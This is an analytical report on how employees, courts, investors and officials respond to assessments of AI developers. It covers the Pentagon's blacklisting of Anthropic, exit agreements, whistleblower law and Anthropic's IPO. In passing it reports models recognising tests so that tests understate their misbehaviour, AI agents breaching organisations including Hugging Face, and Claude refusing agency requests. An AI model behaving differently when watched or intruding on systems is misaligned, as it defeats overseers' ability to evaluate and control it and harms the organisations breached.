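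The Pentagon's case starts from what a military customer needs. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a four-page memo that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation and that a hostile supplier could disable or alter one in the middle of an operation. He cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its conduct in the press and a question one of its executives had raised about the use of Claude in an operation. In November he told CNBC that the department's own suppliers develop weapons, so a model they may not use for that purpose puts the supply chain at risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts. (The restrictions he described were broader than the two in the court's account.)

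This reflects a sensible idea of trustworthiness. A commander wants to know that a tool will carry out every lawful order, because a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. By that standard, a developer with firm principles is a less dependable supplier, at least where its principles differ from the customer's. Many people who downloaded Claude that weekend saw the same refusal as proof of integrity. Both views could be right under Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity, which is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

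The argument for Anthropic is that it had been open about its limits and had no means of sabotage. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It could enforce the two bans only through the contract. Its chief executive had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the chief executive about the contract to say "I think we are very close here", which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

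### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in the first case. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. That left "trust" as the only factor specific to Anthropic. The court found that the government had in fact been punishing the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

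On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it was reasonable because Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority also held that the risk did not have to involve malice, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

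The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks rather than to Anthropic's public statements. The law firm finds this hard to reconcile with the California ruling. It also worries that, by the same reasoning, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might count as a supply-chain risk.

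The courts drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, but the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The court also found that the record did not show what the executive had meant by the question about the operation, and that Anthropic had since confirmed it had no objection. These events are some evidence that Claude might refuse a task, but very weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one. A customer can prepare for refusals by reading the terms and testing the model, whereas a risk of sabotage would be a reason to remove the model everywhere.

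On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before finding reasons for it. They also warned that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

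Until then the second designation stands, and it binds companies that had no part in the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that contractors with the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the department tells them to. A defence contractor could consider Anthropic the most trustworthy developer and still have to remove Claude from that work.

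### What it costs to leave

The government's withdrawal from Claude also shows how much the difficulty of switching can vary. An individual can switch in an evening by exporting old chats and importing them elsewhere. Some federal agencies moved almost as fast. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The health department told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

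A customer can keep relying on a developer it says it distrusts, at least until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon had called the risk unacceptable, but it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, so removing it also meant changing their systems. CNBC reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

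Buyers may also use a model from a developer they distrust if it is capable enough. In April, while defending the blacklisting in court, the government was discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and buyers who need that ability have few alternatives.

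An official label can cost a developer much more than a bad grade. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These were the company's own projections, made while it was seeking emergency relief. The label could do this kind of damage because contractors had to obey it even if they doubted it or had no better alternative, either of which would weaken the effect of an ordinary assessment.

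Businesses can lower the cost of switching developers before they need to switch. A firm can keep its software compatible with more than one developer's models, test a second model on its own tasks and negotiate help with the transition in advance. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between two developers, moving was worth $44,000 before switching costs. With a switching cost of $50,000, the firm would stay whatever the rival's test result. If preparation cut that cost to $30,000, the result would determine whether the firm should move, and the preparation would pay for itself if it cost less than $14,000.

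## What employees do with an assessment

Unlike most users, investors and courts, employees can compare an assessment with what they see at work. A customer may read that a developer tests every model before release, but the engineer who runs the tests knows whether the team finished them. Employees also supply some of the evidence that assessors use. Auditors interview them, and the AI Safety Index grades developers partly on how they treat whistleblowers.

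In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time to complain. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave, but less once that person has gone.

For staff at an AI developer, exit and voice cover choosing an employer, deciding whether to stay or resign, objecting internally, signing open letters and reporting to the authorities.

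### Choosing an employer

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, made the same move in May 2024, after writing that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Reputation matters to some employees, but two cases can't show how many.

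In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

Safety reputation would explain why Anthropic kept more people than OpenAI, but not why Google DeepMind kept almost as many as Anthropic. SaferAI's 2025 ratings put Google DeepMind last of these four companies and OpenAI a close second. Google DeepMind may have kept people partly through non-compete agreements, which it has reportedly used in Britain to stop them from joining a rival for up to a year.

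Pay and equity don't neatly explain the differences in retention either. OpenAI and Meta both paid very well and kept the fewest people. Rising share values can't easily explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because investors' valuations of both companies more than tripled between early 2024 and March 2025. Anthropic's rose from about $18 billion to $61.5 billion, and OpenAI's from about $86 billion to $300 billion. But the gap may have other causes. A younger company may keep people because their jobs grow with it, and OpenAI went through a leadership crisis in this period.

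Chance could also explain Anthropic's two-point lead over Google DeepMind. If Anthropic's figure comes from about 150 people, random variation could easily move it six points either way. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. A better test of safety reputation would compare how many candidates accepted a developer's offers just before and just after its grade changed, with pay held constant. No developer appears to have published such figures. SignalFire's figures are also too old to show how staff reacted when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

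### Unvested equity and the cost of leaving

Developers usually pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Someone who leaves early forfeits the rest.

Suppose an engineer has $3 million of shares that will vest over the next three years. A rival she fully trusts offers the same salary and $1.2 million of shares over the same period, so moving would cost her $1.8 million. She would give up $4 million to avoid spending those years at an untrustworthy developer. If *q* is the probability she gives to her present employer being trustworthy, she should leave when (1 − *q*) × $4 million is more than $1.8 million, which happens when *q* is below 55%.

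If she is 70% confident that the developer is trustworthy, she should stay. If a damning audit lowers her confidence to 50%, the expected cost of staying rises from $1.2 million to $2 million, and she should leave. But if her employer's shares double in value first, moving will cost her $4.8 million. By her own estimates, she should then stay even if she is certain that the developer is untrustworthy. A rising share price can therefore stop an assessment from affecting what employees do, although someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares may find it easier to leave.

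Vesting dates also affect when people leave. Many companies release no shares until an employee's first anniversary, so someone who loses trust after 11 months has a reason to stay another month. An assessor therefore can't assume that people resign as soon as they lose trust. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested. That is some evidence that he meant what he said, because someone leaving out of boredom could have waited for the shares.

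### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, or the chance to sell it.

These terms penalised employees for speaking up after they left. If the engineer above also had $1 million of vested shares, she could lose all of them by criticising her former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

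Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the provision and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with similar provisions and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The publicity probably led to this, because OpenAI acted quickly and withdrew exactly the terms that Vox had exposed.

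The agreements also distorted the evidence available to assessors. If 30 former employees had serious concerns and 27 of them had signed, outsiders could hear from at most three. So until May 2024, the silence of OpenAI's former staff was poor evidence that they had no complaints. An assessor should ask every developer for its standard exit agreement before drawing conclusions from what former employees say or don't say.

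### Objecting together

Outsiders rarely learn about objections that employees raise internally. Some developers don't clearly tell staff how to raise them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy. Employees who think their managers aren't listening can write an open letter together, which spreads the risk among those who sign.

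The most successful letter came from OpenAI's staff in November 2023. On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In the letter, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board.

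In Hirschman's terms, the employees' complaint had force because almost all of them could leave at once. But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so it is unclear how much the letter achieved by itself. The letter is also weak evidence that Altman deserved the staff's trust. Most of them didn't know what the board knew, and the crisis threatened a share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and made many of them rich.

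In June 2024, a much smaller group of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop banning criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests they feared the consequences.

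California later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, one of the things the signatories had wanted. But the law came 15 months after the letter, and many other people had campaigned for it, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

Employees have also objected to military work. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive to reject classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that the contract's broad wording left few enforceable limits on how the military could use Google's AI. Google signed anyway, as did OpenAI and six other companies.

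In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The 2026 letter was less successful, perhaps because far fewer people signed it (less than half a percent of the workforce at Google's parent company), because rivals were ready to take the work, or because developers had generally become keener on defence contracts by then.

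### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter signed by employees of several AI developers, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared in late July 2026. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. One copy lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the total was 1,224 a day after the letter's release.

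The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, and they disagreed about whether anyone should use them, although CNN's headline described a call for a slowdown. Danny Sawyer, a signatory at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

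Signing this letter was much safer than signing the one against Google's Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter when CNN asked about it, so their employees didn't show much courage or independence by signing.

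The number of signatures can also be misleading, because the signatories read the same research and talk to one another, so their views aren't independent. They are still well placed to judge how quickly their own work is becoming automated, so the letter is good evidence that many insiders take the prospect seriously. But it doesn't help anyone choose between developers, since people at all the leading American developers signed.

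On the day of CNN's report, Altman suggested in a podcast that companies might have to pace development. It is unclear whether the letter influenced him, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face the week before, and Altman said that this incident was raising long-term questions about the pace of progress.

### Reporting to the authorities

An employee with evidence of a specific danger may achieve more by taking it to an official who can demand documents. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of such agreements as a reason for new legislation.

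Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter objected that many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 and the proposed federal act both cover some dangers even when no one has broken a law.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
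| Status | In force since January 2026 | Apply to the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help them | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | AI-related breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone obtain state-of-the-art AI |
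| Who may receive the report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages |

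SB 53 covers the fewest people. A researcher in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, might see that the company had skipped a promised test but would probably not count as responsible for handling safety incidents. A separate California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company and to update them monthly on its response.

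In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. EU rules also protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. But this protection works through the laws of member states. An engineer who reports her employer from San Francisco and then loses her job would probably have to rely on American law.

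The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people than SB 53 and offer clearer compensation. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights, so a developer could not use an exit agreement like OpenAI's to remove them.

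The bill still has some serious gaps. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want changes. Their main worry about its wording is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it. A developer could point to almost any response, such as setting up a committee, and argue that the employee had no protection.

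The bill also leaves out people who work for outside evaluators, because the developer does not employ them. It would not protect a tester at an independent organisation who found that a developer had published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies as a warning. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company, so Congress had to amend it in 2010.

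The compensation may also be too small for well-paid staff. If the engineer in the earlier example earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for a year, double back pay would give her $600,000. She might also lose $3 million of unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues note that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want the bill to cover it explicitly. They also want it to protect employees' immigration status, because a foreign researcher who loses her job could also lose the right to stay in the country.

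The bill also would not reward people for reporting, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme can. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but that it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

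Whistleblower protections could also come as part of a broader law. A draft House bill released in June 2026 combined them with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. One of its authors told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that Congress might combine the bills that grew out of the draft in time for a December vote. Employees in California would be worse off if a weaker federal rule replaced SB 53's protections, so they have reason to compare any such package with what they already have.

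### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. On X, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of racing towards AI that could improve itself and escape human control. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* describes his departure as one of the first from Anthropic over safety, although a safety researcher had left earlier in the year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

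Coxon found Anthropic's efforts sincere and did not think the company had deceived him about safety. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his statement that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to build such AI first because nobody else would behave responsibly.

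A scorecard can help someone like Coxon move from a worse developer to a better one, but a relative ranking doesn't address his later objection to the race itself. Whistleblower law would not help him much either, because a general warning about an industry probably isn't a report of a specific danger, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers posts on X.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while remaining at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he also wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one.

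The two men's statements are much better evidence about conditions inside Anthropic than about the future. Coxon could see how colleagues talked and what they worked on, and Hubinger is well placed to know whether the company has a plan. Hubinger's admission is especially informative because it reflects badly on work he leads. Neither man has seen a superintelligent system, so the 10% is a judgement that other experts can reasonably dispute.

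Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted these statements, because Amodei had already signed Pacing the Frontier in July and AI agents had broken into several organisations over the summer. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race.

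His effect on lawmakers is equally unclear. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the resignation added to pressure on Congress. Two representatives announced a bill on rogue AI agents the day after he resigned, but they cited the attack on Hugging Face as their example. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills later in September.

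### Whether objectors should stay

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and are most likely to improve it, are often the first to leave. Suppose a group of ten decides by majority vote whether to delay a risky model, and six members are cautious. If two of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who favour release, the cautious side loses its majority. The resignations make the next release more likely, even though an outsider might see them as a victory for safety.

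This argument is strongest for people with real authority, such as members of a safety committee, and much weaker for an engineer whose objections nobody has to consider. Leaving also deprives the developer of skilled labour. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his departure presumably slowed Anthropic's progress more than it weakened its safety work, though the slowdown was probably small if the company could easily replace him.

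People who leave can still speak up, unless they have signed away the right to. They may get more attention than they did inside the company, as Coxon did, but they lose access to new information, so what they know soon goes out of date. Hubinger shows that an employee can criticise a developer without leaving, at least if the employee is senior and the developer tolerates criticism. A junior employee, or one whose visa depends on the job, may not have the same freedom.

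Employees can also make excuses for staying. Hirschman observed that the more harm an organisation can do, the more easily its members believe they must stay to prevent something worse. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. An AI researcher can reason the same way about every new model, while more shares vest and the cost of leaving rises. Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions, rather than keep their heads down on the grounds that the technology is coming anyway.

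There is no good evidence on whether protest resignations or internal objections have changed AI developers' behavior more. Employees who decide to stay can at least write down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model without running a test it had promised, and show the list to a friend who doesn't work there.

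## What investors and insurers do with an assessment

Unvested shares make it expensive for employees to leave a developer, but the shares are worth only what investors will pay for them. Investors may pay less for shares in an untrustworthy developer because its conduct could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. Some investors also object to certain conduct even when it is profitable, just as some people refuse to own tobacco shares.

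An investor who cares only about returns will buy a careless developer's shares if they are cheap enough. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* quotes an analyst, Trevor Noren, who thinks "model misbehavior" matters to investors because it could stop Anthropic from growing. An investor who objects to careless conduct itself may refuse to buy at any price, and may accept a lower return from a developer that holds back a risky model.

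### How a possible incident affects a valuation

Suppose a developer would be worth $1.5 trillion if it had no risk of a serious incident. An incident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people and cost the developer $300 billion in fines, lost business and compensation. The compensation would cover $100 billion of the damage, and the people harmed would bear the other $900 billion.

| Chance of an incident | Expected cost to the developer | Value of the developer | Expected harm that others bear |
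|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 billion | $1,494 billion | $18 billion |
| 10% | $30 billion | $1,470 billion | $90 billion |

If a bad assessment raises an investor's estimate of the chance of an incident from 2% to 10%, the developer's value falls by $24 billion, or 1.6%. The expected harm to others rises by $72 billion, but this does not affect the valuation because shareholders don't pay for it. If courts made the developer pay for all the damage, an incident would cost it $1.2 trillion, and even a 2% chance would take $24 billion off its value. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so damage beyond what the company is worth would still not affect the valuation.

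Investors who own shares in every large company also have a financial reason to care about harm a developer does to other companies. If the developer's agents shut down a bank, these investors lose money on their bank shares. They still have no financial reason to care about harm to people whose losses don't reduce any company's profits.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), he writes that the prospectus presents harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else. He adds that some of the costs to others could eventually reach shareholders,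 as would happen in the example if courts ordered more compensation.

### Whether money follows a rating

The best evidence that investors respond to ratings comes from sustainability ratings of investment funds. In March 2016, the fund-rating company Morningstar began giving more than 20,000 funds between one and five globes, based on the sustainability of the companies they owned. The worst 10% got one globe and the best 10% got five. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) estimated that the lowest rating caused net withdrawals of more than $12 billion and the highest rating caused net investment of more than $24 billion.

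Investors largely ignored the ratings in between, as well as the detailed scores Morningstar had used to calculate the globes. This fits the earlier evidence that people respond to simple grades. Morningstar published the ratings for all the funds at once, so changes in the funds probably did not cause the sudden change in flows.

Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that the highly rated funds later performed better. But participants in their experiment expected higher returns from funds with more globes. Some of the money may therefore have come from people who were mistaken about returns, though they also found signs that people cared about sustainability for its own sake.

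A similar rating of AI developers may influence investors less. Investors can leave a one-globe fund for another that owns many of the same companies, but those who want to invest in advanced AI have few developers to choose from. Sustainability raters also often disagree, so investors might have responded less to the globes if they had seen several ratings at once.

When investors avoid a company, others may take their place. Anthropic's share offering attracted orders for more shares than were available, so a fund that stayed away over safety probably left more shares for other buyers. A boycott would have cost Anthropic money only if enough funds had joined it to lower the price.

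### Why a prospectus carries more weight than a blog post

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. American law exposes a company to much greater liability for a false statement in a prospectus than for one in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact it should have included. They do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

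Suppose the shares, which Anthropic sold at $83, fall to $60 after investors discover such a falsehood. Each buyer could claim up to $23 a share. Claims on all 980 million shares in the offering would total about $22.5 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps the fine for a single false statement at $1 million.

Someone who sues over a blog post generally has to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They must also have bought or sold shares, which rules out most readers of a private developer's blog. Prospective investors should therefore believe a claim in a prospectus more readily than the same claim on the company's website.

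The SEC does not check the facts for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover, as American prospectuses must, that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. The law also protects opinions more than facts. In a 2015 case involving the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by writing "We believe our safeguards are adequate" than by writing "we tested every model before release".

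Liability can also make a developer less willing to talk about danger. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The company has an incentive to be thorough in the prospectus and more guarded elsewhere.

### What the warnings say about Anthropic

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They fill 38 of the more than 250 pages of the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

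The difference is poor evidence that Anthropic is the more careful of the two. Warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so a careless developer with good lawyers might publish just as many. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. A developer can warn that its models "could" cause harm whether it tests them for months or not at all.

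Other warnings are more useful, such as the admission in the September draft that Anthropic is less able to assess its models' safety because they can tell when they are being tested. An investor can use this to judge how far to trust the company's test results. In the earlier example of a model that recognises tests, the tests understated its rate of misbehaviour fivefold. An investor who relied on such tests and put the chance of an incident at 2% when it was really 10% would overvalue the developer in the table by $24 billion.

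But the warning doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, whose models can also recognise tests. The companies' system cards had already disclosed this.

Figures on safety work would help investors more. The draft set out plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Hindustan Times reported that it gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That figure is some help, but the company chose the week, which may not be typical, and a large safety budget doesn't prove that the work is good.

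In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the filing to be mostly boilerplate. He blogs as thezvi and has criticised Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly. He concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

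On 19 November, the first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. He said neither business nor political pressure would change this, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, investors should expect Anthropic to keep up with its rivals. It will be hard to show that Amodei has broken his promise, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

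### Suits over statements about AI and safety

So far, prominent cases about companies' statements on AI have mostly concerned what the technology can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. In June 2025 Apple shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had misled them about how soon it could deliver a more advanced version of its assistant Siri.

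The SEC's case against Boeing is a closer precedent for claims about safety. The SEC alleged that after a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, despite knowing that one of the plane's flight-control systems posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the charges without admitting or denying them. An AI developer that called a model safe while hiding a known flaw could face a similar case if investors relied on the claim.

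Courts often dismiss suits over a company's general praise of itself, such as "safety is our priority", because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Such statements are also the least useful to an assessor.

A warning can also be misleading. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders alleged that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let claims over the warning proceed, because a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has happened as a mere possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024, which left the ruling in place. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations. If it had then told investors only that its models might enter other companies' systems, it would have risked a similar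 claim.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. Boeing's directors settled such a suit in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's minutes could become important evidence in a similar suit, so directors have a personal reason to ask about assessments and record how they responded.

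These duties apply mainly to risks that matter to the company. *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents companies must report to investors, modelled on its rule for cyberattacks. That rule gives a listed company four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Even with such a rule for AI, an incident that seriously harmed a small organisation might not be material to investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion.

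### What strong demand for the shares shows

Anthropic originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that it sold more than 956 million at $83 for about $79.4 billion, and that sales by existing shareholders brought the total to $81.3 billion. (NPR calls the offering a record. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, but Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* puts its total at $85.7 billion once an option to sell extra shares is included.)

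The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that major American indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI.

This doesn't show that investors are confident in Anthropic's safety, because a share price combines everything they expect of a company. Anthropic's revenue, for example, had grown by 1,300% in a year, to $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. At $83 a share and a value of $1.5 trillion, the company had about 18 billion shares, so an increase in the chance of the incident in the earlier example from 2% to 10% would take about $1.33 off each share. The price rose by more than ten times that amount on the first day, so investors could have changed their minds completely about safety without anyone being able to tell from the price.

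Some buyers also had other reasons to invest. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the offer price, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Of these, Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion. Both sell Anthropic computing power or chips, so they can profit from its growth even if the shares do badly. Google was also partly fulfilling an earlier commitment.

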